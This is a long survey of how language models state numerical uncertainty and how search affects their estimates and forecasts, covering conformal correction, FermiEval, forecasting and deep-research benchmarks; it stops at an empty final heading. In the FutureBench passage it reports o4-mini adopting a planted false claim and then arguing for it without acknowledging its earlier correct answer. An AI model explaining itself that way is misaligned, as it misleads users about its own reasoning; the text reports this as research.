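In a LessWrong discussion, *the case for overconfidence is overstated*, one side argues that people's narrow ranges aren't a mistake, because people sensibly give up some accuracy to be informative. For example, someone asked when they will arrive for dinner says "5:30ish" rather than the safer "between 5 and 8". The other side replies that this is fine in conversation, where the listener may want a range that is right half the time, but that people should widen the range when explicitly asked for 90%. This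 reply seems right to me for models too, because FermiEval's prompts stated the percentage each time and coverage hardly changed.

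## Why stated ranges are too narrow, and how statistics can widen them

On FermiEval, GPT-4o mini's 99% ranges contained the answer barely more often than its 90% ranges. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model contains reasonable information about how uncertain an answer is, but that any one response reflects only part of it. They call this the perception tunnel. If so, asking the same question many times should recover the rest. Conformal prediction works regardless of why the ranges are too narrow, but it needs past questions with known answers.

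### The perception tunnel

Let F be the probability distribution that the model could infer from everything it knows about a question. According to the hypothesis, the model bases each response on a slice of F that holds a share β of the total probability, and treats that slice as the whole distribution. All positions of the slice are equally likely. If β is 0.65, one response might use the part of F between the 10th and 75th percentiles, and the next might use the part between the 30th and 95th.

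When a user asks for a 90% range, the model leaves out 5% of the slice at each end, so the range holds 90% of the slice. But the slice holds only 65% of F, so the range holds 0.90 × 0.65 = 58.5% of F. In general, if α is the probability that a range should leave out,

coverage = β × (1 − α)

(The appendix to the FermiEval paper gives (1 − α)/β, which would exceed 100% here, but the product follows from the definitions.) The formula also assumes that F is correct, meaning that the truth falls within any part of F as often as F implies.

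GPT-4o mini's results allow a rough test. The value of β that fits them best is 0.654:

| Level requested | Observed coverage | β implied by this row | Coverage predicted with β = 0.654 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 0.70 | 59% |
| 95% | 59% | 0.62 | 62% |
| 99% | 64% | 0.65 | 65% |

The predictions are off by at most four percentage points, and with 500 questions, chance alone typically moves each figure by about two. However, a model that ignored the requested confidence level and always gave ranges with 62% coverage would fit the results slightly better. Asking for 50% ranges would separate the two explanations, but Epstein and colleagues asked for nothing below 90%. At 50%, coverage would be 33% under the tunnel explanation and still 62% if the model ignored the level. Rounding to whole powers of ten may also have hidden some real widening of the ranges.

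When Qin and Andriushchenko asked three newer models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges, the models gave wider ranges at higher confidence levels. They didn't widen them enough, so coverage fell further short at the higher levels. The tunnel theory predicts this pattern because the shortfall is (1 − β) times the level, but almost any other theory in which models widen their ranges too little predicts it too.

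Underconfidence is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Since β cannot exceed 1, coverage should never exceed the stated level. Yet Renda and colleagues found that models were underconfident on the job statistics, and Michael and colleagues found the same for guesses about age at death that only had to be within twenty years. F may have been too wide in those cases, but then the tunnel explains only part of the miscalibration.

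### Asking many times

If the hypothesis holds, a simple way to correct a 90% range is to ask the question many times, then run the range from the 5th percentile of all the lower bounds to the 95th percentile of all the upper bounds.

To see why this works, take β = 0.65 again and measure positions in F from 0 to 1. Each lower bound lies 5% of the way into its slice, which is 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.0325 above the slice's start. The slice can start anywhere from 0 to 0.35, so the lower bounds spread evenly between 0.0325 and 0.3825. Their 5th percentile is at 0.0325 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.05, which is exactly the 5th percentile of F. In symbols,

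αβ/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2

β cancels out, so the user doesn't need to know how narrow the tunnel is. The upper bounds work the same way. The repair would also be fairly cheap. With β = 0.65, the lowest of thirty lower bounds and the highest of thirty upper bounds, all from requests for 99% ranges, would enclose about 97% of F on average.

Taking the median of the lower bounds and the median of the upper bounds would not help. These medians are at the 0.2075 and 0.7925 quantiles of F, so 58.5% of F lies between them, the same as for a single range.

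Epstein and colleagues report no test of the repair. The closest is in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, where three models gave thirty 90% ranges for each of eight questions. According to the paper's tables, GPT-5's individual ranges contained the truth 74% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 66% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 54%. When the researchers averaged each model's bounds, the resulting ranges contained the truth on six of the eight questions for GPT-5, six for Claude and five for Gemini. That is little better than the individual ranges, as expected from the tunnel. Ranges averaged across all three models contained the truth on all eight questions, partly because the models erred in opposite directions. For the cost of rebuilding the New York subway, for example, GPT-5 and Gemini typically answered about twice the reference value of $450 billion, while Claude answered well under it. Eight questions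 are too few to show much either way.

The repair also needs a model's answers to vary enough from one attempt to the next, and they probably don't in the 15 small models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested. In a typical team of five copies, the middle half of the answers spanned only 0.21 powers of ten (a factor of 1.6), while the median error was a factor of about 70. If those errors came from slices of a correct F, the answers would have to span something like a whole power of ten. The error common to all of a model's answers to a question made up about 91% of the variance of its errors. That figure is consistent with the tunnel, because with β = 0.65 and a bell-shaped F the common part would be about 94%, but it is weaker evidence than the spread because a few extreme answers can dominate a variance.

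Fortuna and Bertalanič also raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models. The typical span rose from 0.10 to 0.44 powers of ten, which is still too narrow. For these models, F itself seems to be wrong, and asking more often wouldn't correct it. Stronger models that reason before answering might do better, so the repair is still worth testing properly.

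### Other explanations

Michael and colleagues favour a simpler account of the hard-easy effect, in which stated confidence is just a noisy signal of accuracy. When questions get harder, confidence falls less than accuracy does. Unlike the tunnel account, this one can also explain underconfidence on easy questions. They don't think noise explains everything, because a model may also lack relevant facts without any sign that they are missing. For example, a model with no information about a company's second-largest division can't widen its range to allow for it.

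Reasoning may itself narrow the range. Epstein and colleagues suggest in an appendix that once a model has written out one line of reasoning, it treats that reasoning's assumptions as settled. Michael and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to estimate confidence from token probabilities, the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. Reasoning that already contained "therefore the answer should be: C" inflated the probability of C. But Hobor and colleagues found comparable overconfidence in the two models that answered without extended reasoning, so extended reasoning can't be the only cause.

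Training may also make stated ranges too narrow. Developers adjust commercial models to produce answers that people rate highly, and if people prefer confident answers, this may teach models to sound more certain than they should. Rewarding a model only for correct answers doesn't discourage overconfidence either, because a wrong answer earns the same reward however confident it was. Xu and colleagues report that adding the Brier score to the reward improves both accuracy and calibration. In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026), rewarding a model for its whole spread of answers made that spread a better guide to its errors than two other training methods did. Such training might also make the repeated-question repair more useful.

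Users can't retrain a commercial model, and rephrasing the request may not help much. Renda and colleagues tried different system prompts, temperatures, levels of reasoning effort and ways of asking for a distribution, and none made a substantial difference.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

The version of conformal prediction that Epstein and colleagues use, called split conformal prediction, has five steps:

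1. Ask the model for ranges on n questions whose answers are known.
2. For each question, measure how far the truth lies outside the range. If it lies inside, the error is negative and equals minus the distance to the nearer bound.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Calculate k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and find the kth smallest error.
5. Move both bounds of every new range outwards by that amount.

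With 19 past questions and a 90% target, k is 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. Suppose that 12 of the 19 ranges contained the truth, and the other seven missed by 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.6 powers of ten. The 18th smallest error is 1.5, so each new range is extended by 1.5 powers of ten at each end, and "a million to a hundred million" becomes "32,000 to 3.2 billion". If the model had been underconfident, the 18th smallest error could have been negative, in which case the new ranges would have shrunk.

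The method works because, if the new question is of the same kind as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked by size with the past errors. In 18 of those places, it is no larger than the 18th smallest past error, so the widened range contains the truth with a probability of at least 18/20, or 90%. This result doesn't depend on how the model produced its ranges or how its errors are distributed.

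The same fact limits what a small set of past questions can guarantee. With 19 past questions, the new error has a 1 in 20 chance of being larger than all the past ones, so widening by even the largest past error guarantees only 95% coverage. A 99% target requires that chance to be at most 1 in 100, which takes at least 99 past questions. In general, an allowed miss rate of α requires at least 1/α − 1 past questions, which is 9 for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With only the minimum number, the largest past error determines the width of every new range.

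Hobor and colleagues advise collecting at least 15 past questions for each model and subject. That is too few for their 95% target, since 15 questions can guarantee coverage of at most 15/16, or about 94%.

### Adding a fixed amount or scaling the width

FermiEval states bounds as powers of ten, so widening a range by 1.5 powers of ten on each side divides the lower bound and multiplies the upper bound by about 32. The adjustment is the same whether the model was nearly certain or guessing.

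Hobor and colleagues couldn't add one fixed amount, because their questions ran from percentages to values in the thousands. They divided each past error by the width of the range the model had given. If q is the value found in step 4 from these ratios, the new range is

estimate ± q × (width of the original range)

Suppose a model estimates a share of the population at 18%, with a range of 16% to 20%. The range is 4 points wide, so q = 2 extends it to 8 points on each side of the estimate, or 10% to 26%. Hobor and colleagues found that q was usually between 2 and 5. These values make the ranges 4 to 10 times as wide, rather than 2 to 5 times as the paper describes, because the formula applies q on both sides of the estimate. With q = 5, the range in the example becomes −2% to 38%, and a share can't be negative.

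Scaling makes sense if a model gives wider ranges when its estimates are worse, but the evidence for that is mixed. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* found a rank correlation between relative width and relative error of 0.57 for GPT-5, 0.51 for Claude and 0.28 for Gemini, though some of this may only reflect that certain questions were harder for every attempt. Renda and colleagues found that stated uncertainty was a good guide to error on health statistics but not necessarily on jobs or companies. When a model gives the same number for both bounds, as FermiEval allows, the width is zero, so scaling has no effect, but adding a fixed amount still widens the range.

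### What the corrections achieved

After conformal correction, the coverage of all three commercial models that Epstein and colleagues tested was close to the requested level. Interval scores also improved for every model at every level. The paper's text reports average reductions of 25.2% at the 90% level, 27.8% at 95% and 59.4% at 99%, which agree with its table of scores. The abstract reports a 54% improvement, but that matches only GPT-4o mini at the 99% level, where the score fell from 237.6 to 109.0.

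Epstein and colleagues also tried to get better ranges from GPT-4o mini without asking for a range. They asked for a single whole power of ten and read the probabilities the model assigned to possible first tokens of its answer. They then added numbers to the range, most probable first, until their combined probability passed the target. For example, if the model gives 50% to 6, 25% to 7, 10% to 5 and 8% to 8, these add up to 93%, so the 90% range is 5 to 8.

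| Level | Coverage, stated ranges | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated ranges | Score, token probabilities | Score, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Token probabilities gave much better coverage than stated ranges, but their score at the 90% level was worse, so wider ranges or large misses outweighed the gain in coverage. Conformal correction had the best score at every level. Epstein and colleagues present token probabilities as an option that needs few resources when no past answers are available, although their method also tunes one setting on training questions. The other two commercial models couldn't be tested this way because too few of their token probabilities were available.

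The coverage from token probabilities also fits the idea that written reasoning narrows the range of answers a model considers, since here the model had to answer without reasoning first. In Michael and colleagues' tests, when GPT-4o and two Llama models reasoned before answering, their token probabilities were no better calibrated than their stated confidence, and often slightly worse.

At the 99% level, the correction achieved the right coverage only by making the ranges much wider, so even the corrected ranges would be of little use. Their score of 109 is what a range spanning 109 powers of ten would get if it always contained the truth. A few extreme questions probably account for much of that score, because the test allows answers from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

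Hobor and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each model, effort level and dataset, using 30% of the answers, and tested it on the rest. Coverage rose from between 9% and 44% to near 95% for most of these combinations. Each dataset had 100 questions, so each correction rested on at most 30 past answers. With 30 answers and a 95% target, the largest error sets the width of all the new ranges, which helps to explain why they had to become so wide.

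Fortuna and Bertalanič also tried to correct the estimates themselves, but this gained little. They fitted a straight line from the logarithm of each model's estimate to the logarithm of the true value, and applied it to questions they had held back. The error of single answers fell by a median of 2.7%. The line removed each model's general tendency to guess high or low, but it applied the same correction to every estimate of a million from a given model, even when that estimate was too high for one question and too low for another.

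### How far the guarantee reaches

A corrected 90% range contains the true answer 90% of the time on average over questions, but the chance can be higher or lower for a particular question. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, ranges that contain the answer 99% of the time on easy questions and 81% on hard ones still meet the guarantee. A user who asks mostly hard questions would then get coverage close to 81%.

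The guarantee is also an average over the possible sets of past questions. With 19 questions, an unlucky set can make the correction too small. If the errors vary continuously, true coverage falls below 81% for about one set in ten, even though it averages 90% over all sets. With 500 past questions, true coverage would usually be between 88% and 92%.

The more serious condition is that new questions must resemble the old ones. Both experiments met this condition by design, and neither tested a correction on a different kind of question. Epstein and colleagues learned and tested their corrections on the same collection of Science Olympiad questions. Hobor and colleagues did so within each dataset, where the questions follow a few templates.

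Renda and colleagues' results suggest that a correction learned on one kind of question could go badly wrong when applied to another. Their models were overconfident about companies and underconfident about jobs. A correction learned on the job questions would tend to narrow the company ranges, which were already too narrow, and one learned on the company questions would widen the job ranges, which were already too wide.

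The condition can also fail in less obvious ways. A new version of a model makes different errors, and the same model may too once it can search the web, so each needs its own correction. Some models in Hobor and colleagues' test declined to answer many of the questions, in some cases a third or more. If the questions they did answer were the easy ones, a correction learned from those may be too small. The correction also has to be learned from questions with known answers, but people often ask for an estimate because nobody has published the number. A company could check a model's ranges against the sizes of 99 well-documented markets, but the market it wants to enter may be new and poorly documented, and the model's errors there could be much larger.

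## Experiments that ask the same questions with and without search

Researchers test whether search improves a model's estimates by giving the same model the same questions with and without search. Search should help when a model knows little about a market, because the model can look it up. A high score by an agent with search doesn't prove that searching helped, since the model may have known the answers already.

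### When the web has only related figures

Hobor and colleagues added a small experiment with search to their test of estimates from memory. They took 25 questions from each of their four datasets and allowed up to five searches per question, at low reasoning effort. Each model used its maker's search tool and decided when to search. Overall, search made the estimates significantly worse, and the estimate made with search was closer to the true value in only 39.8% of comparisons.

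With search, the median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, and did not change significantly for Gemini 3 Flash. Only GPT-5.2 improved. Its median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, and its answers were closer with search on 21 of 32 questions, a split that could easily be chance.

The samples are small. The paper's methods list six models with search, but its results leave out two of them, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. The errors also mix percentage points with salaries and other units, so the size of the changes is hard to interpret.

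Hobor and colleagues conclude that search disrupts models that already know a lot and helps those that don't, but their figures give this little support. In the full memory test at low effort, Claude Sonnet had a higher median error than GPT-5.2 (80% versus 71%), yet of the two, search made only Claude Sonnet worse.

The results by dataset suggest another explanation, that a model may find a published figure for a slightly different quantity and prefer it to its own better guess. Search won 47% of comparisons on international health statistics, 44% on jobs, 38% on personality traits and 25% on the US health survey. Hobor and colleagues deliberately asked for statistics that don't appear in published sources, so a search could usually return only related figures. For example, a search for the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives will easily find the share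 who currently smoke, which was about 14% in 2018 and is much too low. This explanation of the results is conjecture. The paper suggests that retrieved material may interfere with what models already know, but doesn't test the idea.

### Near matches in the news

Search helps far more when somebody has just published the answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions over two weeks in February 2026. Each question was multiple-choice with five options and came from a BBC story published that day in one of six languages. On the questions from the US and Canada, the chatbots were right 89–97% of the time with search and 51–61% without it. Without search, accuracy fell least for GPT-5 (31 percentage points) and most for Grok 4 (46).

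Multiple-choice questions make these scores higher than the accuracy a user would get. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

The chatbots with search still got 1,497 answers wrong, 12% of the total. Three AI models sorted these errors by cause, by majority vote. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had found nothing relevant or not enough. In another 32.7% it had found a source on the right topic that gave different details. Only 3.3% of the errors came from misreading the correct source. The sorting is rough, since all three models agreed on just 54.5% of the errors. Poor retrieval can also come from the chatbot's model as well as the search engine, because the model writes the queries and chooses among the results.

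Many of the errors in the second group come from figures that nearly match the question. When asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant seafarers are Indian, chatbots found English sources that gave 10–12%, while the BBC's Hindi article gave 7%. Other answers gave a country's crude oil imports instead of its total imports, or the number of men who play cricket instead of the number of men and women. In each case the chatbot reported its source accurately, so a reader checking the citation would have missed the mistake without also comparing definitions.

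This shows that near matches lead to wrong answers, but Suzgun and colleagues don't report whether the chatbots would have got those questions right without search, so it's unclear whether search made the answers worse. The test also made such mistakes more likely, because some of the wrong options were near-miss values.

An error in the question can lower accuracy similarly. Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each of 100 questions and added the option "insufficient information". The accuracy of four chatbots fell from 88–96% to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). One altered question asked for the Heritage Foundation's figure on how much of a policy programme the White House had carried out. The news story gave a figure of 53%, but it came from a different organisation. A chatbot that searched for the topic would find the figure and could easily overlook its source.

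### Searching or confirming a guess

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines how much agents rely on memory in BrowseComp, a widely used test of finding obscure facts on the web. Without any tools, one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. This measure is generous, since a model could reach that score even if only 14% of its individual attempts were correct. Still, the result means that a good BrowseComp score partly reflects what a model already knew.

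The researchers then gave six models a search tool over a fixed library of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the right answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleadingly similar documents. On average, the models answered 6.2% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% without search. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. An agent that ignored the useless results and kept its first guess would have scored as well as it did without search.

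This experiment comes closest to testing whether bad search results displace good guesses, and its results suggest that they do. However, the scores don't show whether agents switched to a wrong answer or gave up. Counting a question as correct if any of four attempts succeeds also favors varied guesses, and attempts that read the same misleading documents may vary less. The conditions were also extreme, because a real search usually returns at least some pages that support the correct answer.

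*FutureBench* (2026) documents a model switching from a correct answer to a false one, though with planted passages and questions about names and events. Asked without a passage whom Joe Biden had chosen as health secretary, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly named Xavier Becerra. Given a false passage and a prompt labelled "Verify", it answered Julian Castro. The researchers collected 31 such reversals on more recent events and asked the model to explain itself. It didn't mention its earlier answer or point out the conflict, and in some of the longer explanations it argued for the false claim. The researchers selected these cases because the model had reversed its answer, so they don't show how often reversals happen.

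The search records in *LiveBrowseComp* help explain why agents cope badly with missing evidence. For every model, more than half of the queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had read, and this share grew as the search went on. That isn't necessarily a fault, because human researchers also start from hunches and check them. It is more worrying that when a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three steps only 25–32% of the time.

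The researchers wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.2% (GPT-5.4), which was 14 to 36 percentage points below their scores on BrowseComp. Those differences come from the paper's table of scores, although its summary gives a drop of roughly 25–40 points. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones, so the new questions don't seem to be inherently harder. DeepSeek v3.2 ranked last of the 11 models on BrowseComp but sixth on the new questions, which suggests that scores on older tests are a poor guide to which models search best.

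### Forecasts in four information settings

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, October 2026) is the most recent comparison. Eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, answered 287 yes-or-no questions as if it were 1 July 2026. One question was whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%.

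Each model faced the questions in four settings. In the first it had only its memory. In the second it could search an archive of about 20 million news pages, all captured before 1 July, and some Wikipedia articles as they stood before that date. In the third it could search the live web, but another AI model first checked each page and withheld those containing later information. The fourth setting combined the archive and the screened web. Converted from the paper's 100-point index to Brier scores, where lower is better, the results are:

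| Model | Memory only | News archive | Screened web | Archive and web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.183 | 0.172 | 0.176 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.216 | 0.189 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.183 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.219 | 0.196 | 0.191 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.227 | 0.204 | 0.201 | 0.205 |
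| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.241 | 0.233 |

Search improved every model in every setting, but the gains were modest. Always answering 50% would give a mean squared error of 0.25, and always answering 62%, the share of questions that turned out "yes", would give 0.236. Even GPT-6 Astra, using both sources, had a mean squared error only 31% lower than always answering 50%.

Leakage can't explain most of the improvement, because the archive contains nothing from after 1 July and on its own produced about four fifths of the gain from both sources together. The columns aren't perfectly comparable, since the two GPT-6 models declined to answer more than 20 questions, mostly political ones, when they had only one of the two sources. Having both sources was no better than having one. When Wang and colleagues compared individual forecasts, the one made with both sources was about equally likely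 to be better than both single-source forecasts, worse than both or between them, as one would expect from running the model a third time.

Across the eight models, accuracy from memory had little relation to the gain from search (a rank correlation of 0.24), which counts against the idea that search mainly helps models that know little. The gain was much more closely related to the number of pages a model read (0.83). Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate from memory but read fewer than one page per question, and four other models matched or overtook it once they could search. With only eight models, these correlations are rough, and models that read more also differ in other ways.

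Search performed worse in an earlier run by the same team, with questions set at 1 March 2026. On 232 questions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's Brier score worsened from 0.211 without search to 0.225 with the archive and 0.216 with the screened web. Agents in that run could make only 20 tool calls per question. The later run allowed 100, and this model made an average of 33 when searching the web. The lower limit may have cut research short and made forecasts worse than they would have been with no research, although the two runs also differ in other respects, including the questions.

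Wang and colleagues could compare the models with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, for 54 of the July questions. Every model did worse than the market when answering from memory. With both sources, the leading models did about as well as the market. Three scored slightly higher, but the difference is not meaningful with only 54 questions.

These results are all for probability forecasts. The models also had to forecast the underlying number on 167 of the questions, but Wang and colleagues didn't score those forecasts. QuantSightBench does score numerical forecasts, and it also varies what its models can consult.

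### What search does to confidence

An agent might reasonably be more confident after reading ten pages than after reading none, but two experiments seem to disagree about whether it becomes too confident.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small and now old model, on trivia questions. On one set, the model got 15.5% right from memory, 34.3% with a search tool, and 43.1% with the tool after further training in how to search. On the questions it got wrong all three times, its average confidence rose from 88% without search to 90% with it and 95% after the training. But on mathematics problems, being able to run code made the model less confident in its wrong answers. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in search results, whereas code either runs or fails, but they didn't vary the amount of noise to test this explanation.

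Wang and colleagues found that search improved calibration for seven of their eight models. They sorted the forecasts into ten groups by stated probability and measured calibration as the average gap between that probability and how often the events happened. With both sources, the gap was 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5, although the two had similar Brier scores. With 287 questions in ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a gap of around 0.05 or 0.06 by chance, so GPT-6 Astra's gap was about as small as this test can show. The exception was the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B, whose gap grew from 0.125 to 0.139 with search, although its Brier score improved.

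The results differ partly because the tests measured different things. In the trivia test, accuracy rose by 28 percentage points and confidence in wrong answers by only 7, so the model's overall overconfidence may well have shrunk. A user who receives a wrong answer is still worse off, because the model expresses more confidence in it than it would have without search. The models in the forecasting test are also far more capable, and they gave probabilities for unresolved events, where doubt is easier to justify than on a question with a findable answer.

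### When search helps, does nothing or harms

Search helps most when decisive evidence has appeared since the model's training. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, had 12 models forecast the same 230 events at several dates, with and without tools for searching dated news and running code. All 12 forecast better with the tools. Forecasts made without them were no better late in an event than early on, but with them the average Brier score improved from 0.670 for the earliest third of the forecast dates to 0.606 for the latest third. (These scores count every possible outcome, so they run higher than those in the table.) The score improved by 0.007 between dates with the least new evidence and by 0.071 between those with the most. Ye and colleagues kept only events that their archive covered well, so the gains may be smaller for events with less coverage.

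Search can improve forecasts greatly. On 64 prediction markets that were still open when it made its forecasts, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a system built for forecasting, had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Wang and colleagues asked models whether South Korea's central bank would keep its interest rate unchanged in July 2026, when the bank in fact raised it. Without search, the models relied on a long run of unchanged rates and gave a probability of 60–83%. With search, they found that the committee had split at its last vote and that inflation was speeding up, and none gave a probability above 30%.

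Search doesn't correct a model's mistake when the available sources share it. Before the release of Disney's live-action *Moana*, every published forecast of its opening weekend was too high. With or without search, the models gave a probability of 72–99% that it would make more than $56.6 million, and it made $43.1 million. On 76 of the 287 questions, the models' average Brier score was worse than they would have got by always answering 50%, whether they worked from memory or with both sources. On another 41 questions, it was worse than that baseline only from memory, and on 11 it was worse only with search.

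Search tends to hurt forecasts on particular subjects. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models with and without search on 150 markets on Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events, at five dates in each market's life. Search helped every model overall, but made forecasts worse in six of the 50 combinations of model and date. It helped all ten models on economic and sports questions and hurt seven of the ten on politics. GPT-5.2's Brier score on politics was almost the same as the market's without search and 48% worse than the market's with it. The study had only 30 markets per subject and reports no margins of error, so chance may account for much of that difference. Its date filter, meant to keep out later information, also misses old pages that have since been updated, so the results may overstate how much search helped.

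Wang and colleagues likewise found large gains from search on technology questions and a slight average loss on the 15 geopolitics questions. They suggest that coverage of open conflicts consists largely of commentary and competing predictions, which give an agent little useful evidence.

Individual cases show how search misleads a model that was leaning towards the right answer. One question was whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight by mid-September 2026, which it didn't. Every model put the chance at 40% or less when it had only the news archive, but four went up to between 50% and 75% when they could search the web. Two of those four cited a launch window that had circulated on social media, and gave it more weight than a newer statement from the head of the programme, who expected a launch at the end of the year or later.

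Another question was whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by the same date. Searching lowered every model's probability, to 35% or less with both sources. In the runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the models had found that a gold coin would take months to produce and applied that schedule to all Trump coins. The Mint released a one-dollar coin in time, so in this case information about a similar but different coin replaced a better estimate.

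## Web research tasks with checked answers, and the comparison with human researchers

Somebody has to work out the answers to research questions by hand before anyone can measure how often agents get them right. That takes a long time, so many of these tests are small, and few also measure how well people do under the same conditions.

### Estimates for clients

In *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents*, Mühlbacher, Bosse and Phillips (2024) tested agents on eight tasks modelled on the work of FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-assisted research and forecasts. Several tasks required an estimate, such as how many people in China have a disposable income above 100,000 yuan a year, according to official figures.

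The Chinese government doesn't publish that number, but it publishes the average disposable income of each fifth of the population: 9,215, 20,442, 32,195, 50,220 and 95,055 yuan. The richest fifth averages less than 100,000 yuan, so fewer than 20% of people can be above that level. To narrow this down, an agent has to assume a shape for the income distribution, commonly a log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of incomes form a bell shape. A curve that matches the overall average (41,425 yuan) and the richest fifth's share of all income (46%) puts about 6% of people, or roughly 80 million, above 100,000 yuan.

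An agent can easily go wrong here. A McKinsey report gives about 1%, but it dates from 2006, and Chinese incomes have grown a lot since. Many sources count the "middle class", which often means three-person households earning 100,000 to 500,000 yuan. Others give household income, or separate figures for cities and the countryside.

Another task was to estimate how many people were paying for ChatGPT in June 2024, excluding one plan. An agent could find a claim that the main plan had 3.9 million American subscribers in March, and a figure of 600,000 seats on the Enterprise plan in April. It then had to allow for growth until June and for subscribers outside the United States.

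Mühlbacher and colleagues gave half the marks for the steps and half for the final answer, so an agent that completed every step but couldn't combine the results scored 0.5. The agent with the highest average score used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and delegated subtasks to other agents. OpenAI's o1-preview was less consistent but sometimes did very well. On the income question, it planned its search from the start around the fact that China publishes income figures by fifths. Each agent attempted each task once, and the paper reports no scores for human researchers.

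### Deep Research Bench and its frozen web

The answers to such questions change as new figures appear, so a test on the live web soon goes out of date. For Deep Research Bench, published in May 2025, Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch therefore saved a copy of the web pages that agents were likely to need. They wrote 89 tasks of eight kinds:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Example | What the score measures |
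|---|---|---|---|
| Find Number | 18 | Best reported agent score on a cybersecurity test | Right or wrong |
| Find Dataset | 12 | Number of US stock market flotations each year since 1980 | Share of the required datasets found |
| Validate Claim | 12 | A ChatGPT query uses at least ten times the energy of a Google search | Closeness to the analysts' probability |
| Find Original Source | 11 | Where a claim about phishing first appeared | Right or wrong |
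| Derive Number | 10 | Months until an openly available model beat Google's PaLM on a standard test | Right or wrong |
| Populate Reference Class | 10 | Satellites damaged in accidental collisions | Completeness, and usually accuracy, of the list |
| Gather Evidence | 9 | Environmental impact of language models | Share of the key evidence found |
| Compile Dataset | 7 | US software developer jobs, 2019–2023 | Accuracy and completeness of the rows |

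About 40% of the tasks came from work for clients. For another 25%, the researchers took a published analysis, blocked the agents from reading it and asked them to reproduce its conclusion. The researchers invented the remaining tasks.

The frozen copy holds between 4,000 and 189,000 pages per task. When an agent searches, the system runs a real Google search, discards every result that is not in the frozen copy, and writes new extracts from the saved text of the remaining results. An agent tested a year later can therefore read the same pages. A newer model may still have an advantage, because it may have learned the answer in training.

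Freezing the web can make a task harder, and every agent may fail if the archive lacks a key page. It can also make a task easier by leaving out a page that would mislead agents on the live web. Bosse and colleagues ran 11 models on both the frozen and the live web. The average score was about 0.35 on the frozen web and 0.39 on the live one, and the models ranked in a broadly similar order.

### Numbers and probabilities

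The scoring is strictest for single numbers. In Find Number tasks, an agent gets no credit for the right number if it comes from a poor source. In Derive Number tasks, the prompt forbids estimates and guesses, so every input must come from a source, but on some tasks the answer only has to fall within a reasonable range.

In Validate Claim tasks, the agent gives the probability that a claim is true, and the score depends on how far this is from the probability that human analysts gave. If a is the agent's probability and h the analysts',

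score = 1 − |a − h| ÷ max(h, 1 − h)

If the analysts say 80% and the agent says 60%, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. An agent that found proof of the claim and said 100% would also score 0.75, even though its answer was better than the analysts'. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that a superhuman agent could lose marks this way.

The formula also gives fairly high scores to uninformed guesses. Always answering 50% scores at least 0.5 on every claim, and 0.625 on any claim where the analysts considered one side 80% likely. The agents with live search averaged 0.62, which shows little skill unless the analysts were usually much more confident than 80%. Models without tools averaged 0.61, which suggests that research made almost no difference on these tasks.

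The tools mattered much more for the Derive Number and Gather Evidence tasks, which the models were effectively unable to answer correctly without them. Even with tools, no agent or commercial product did well at gathering evidence. Bosse and colleagues warn against comparing scores between kinds of task, because the individual tasks differ too much. For example, a higher score for finding numbers than for deriving them wouldn't prove that agents are better at finding them.

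### The estimated human ceiling

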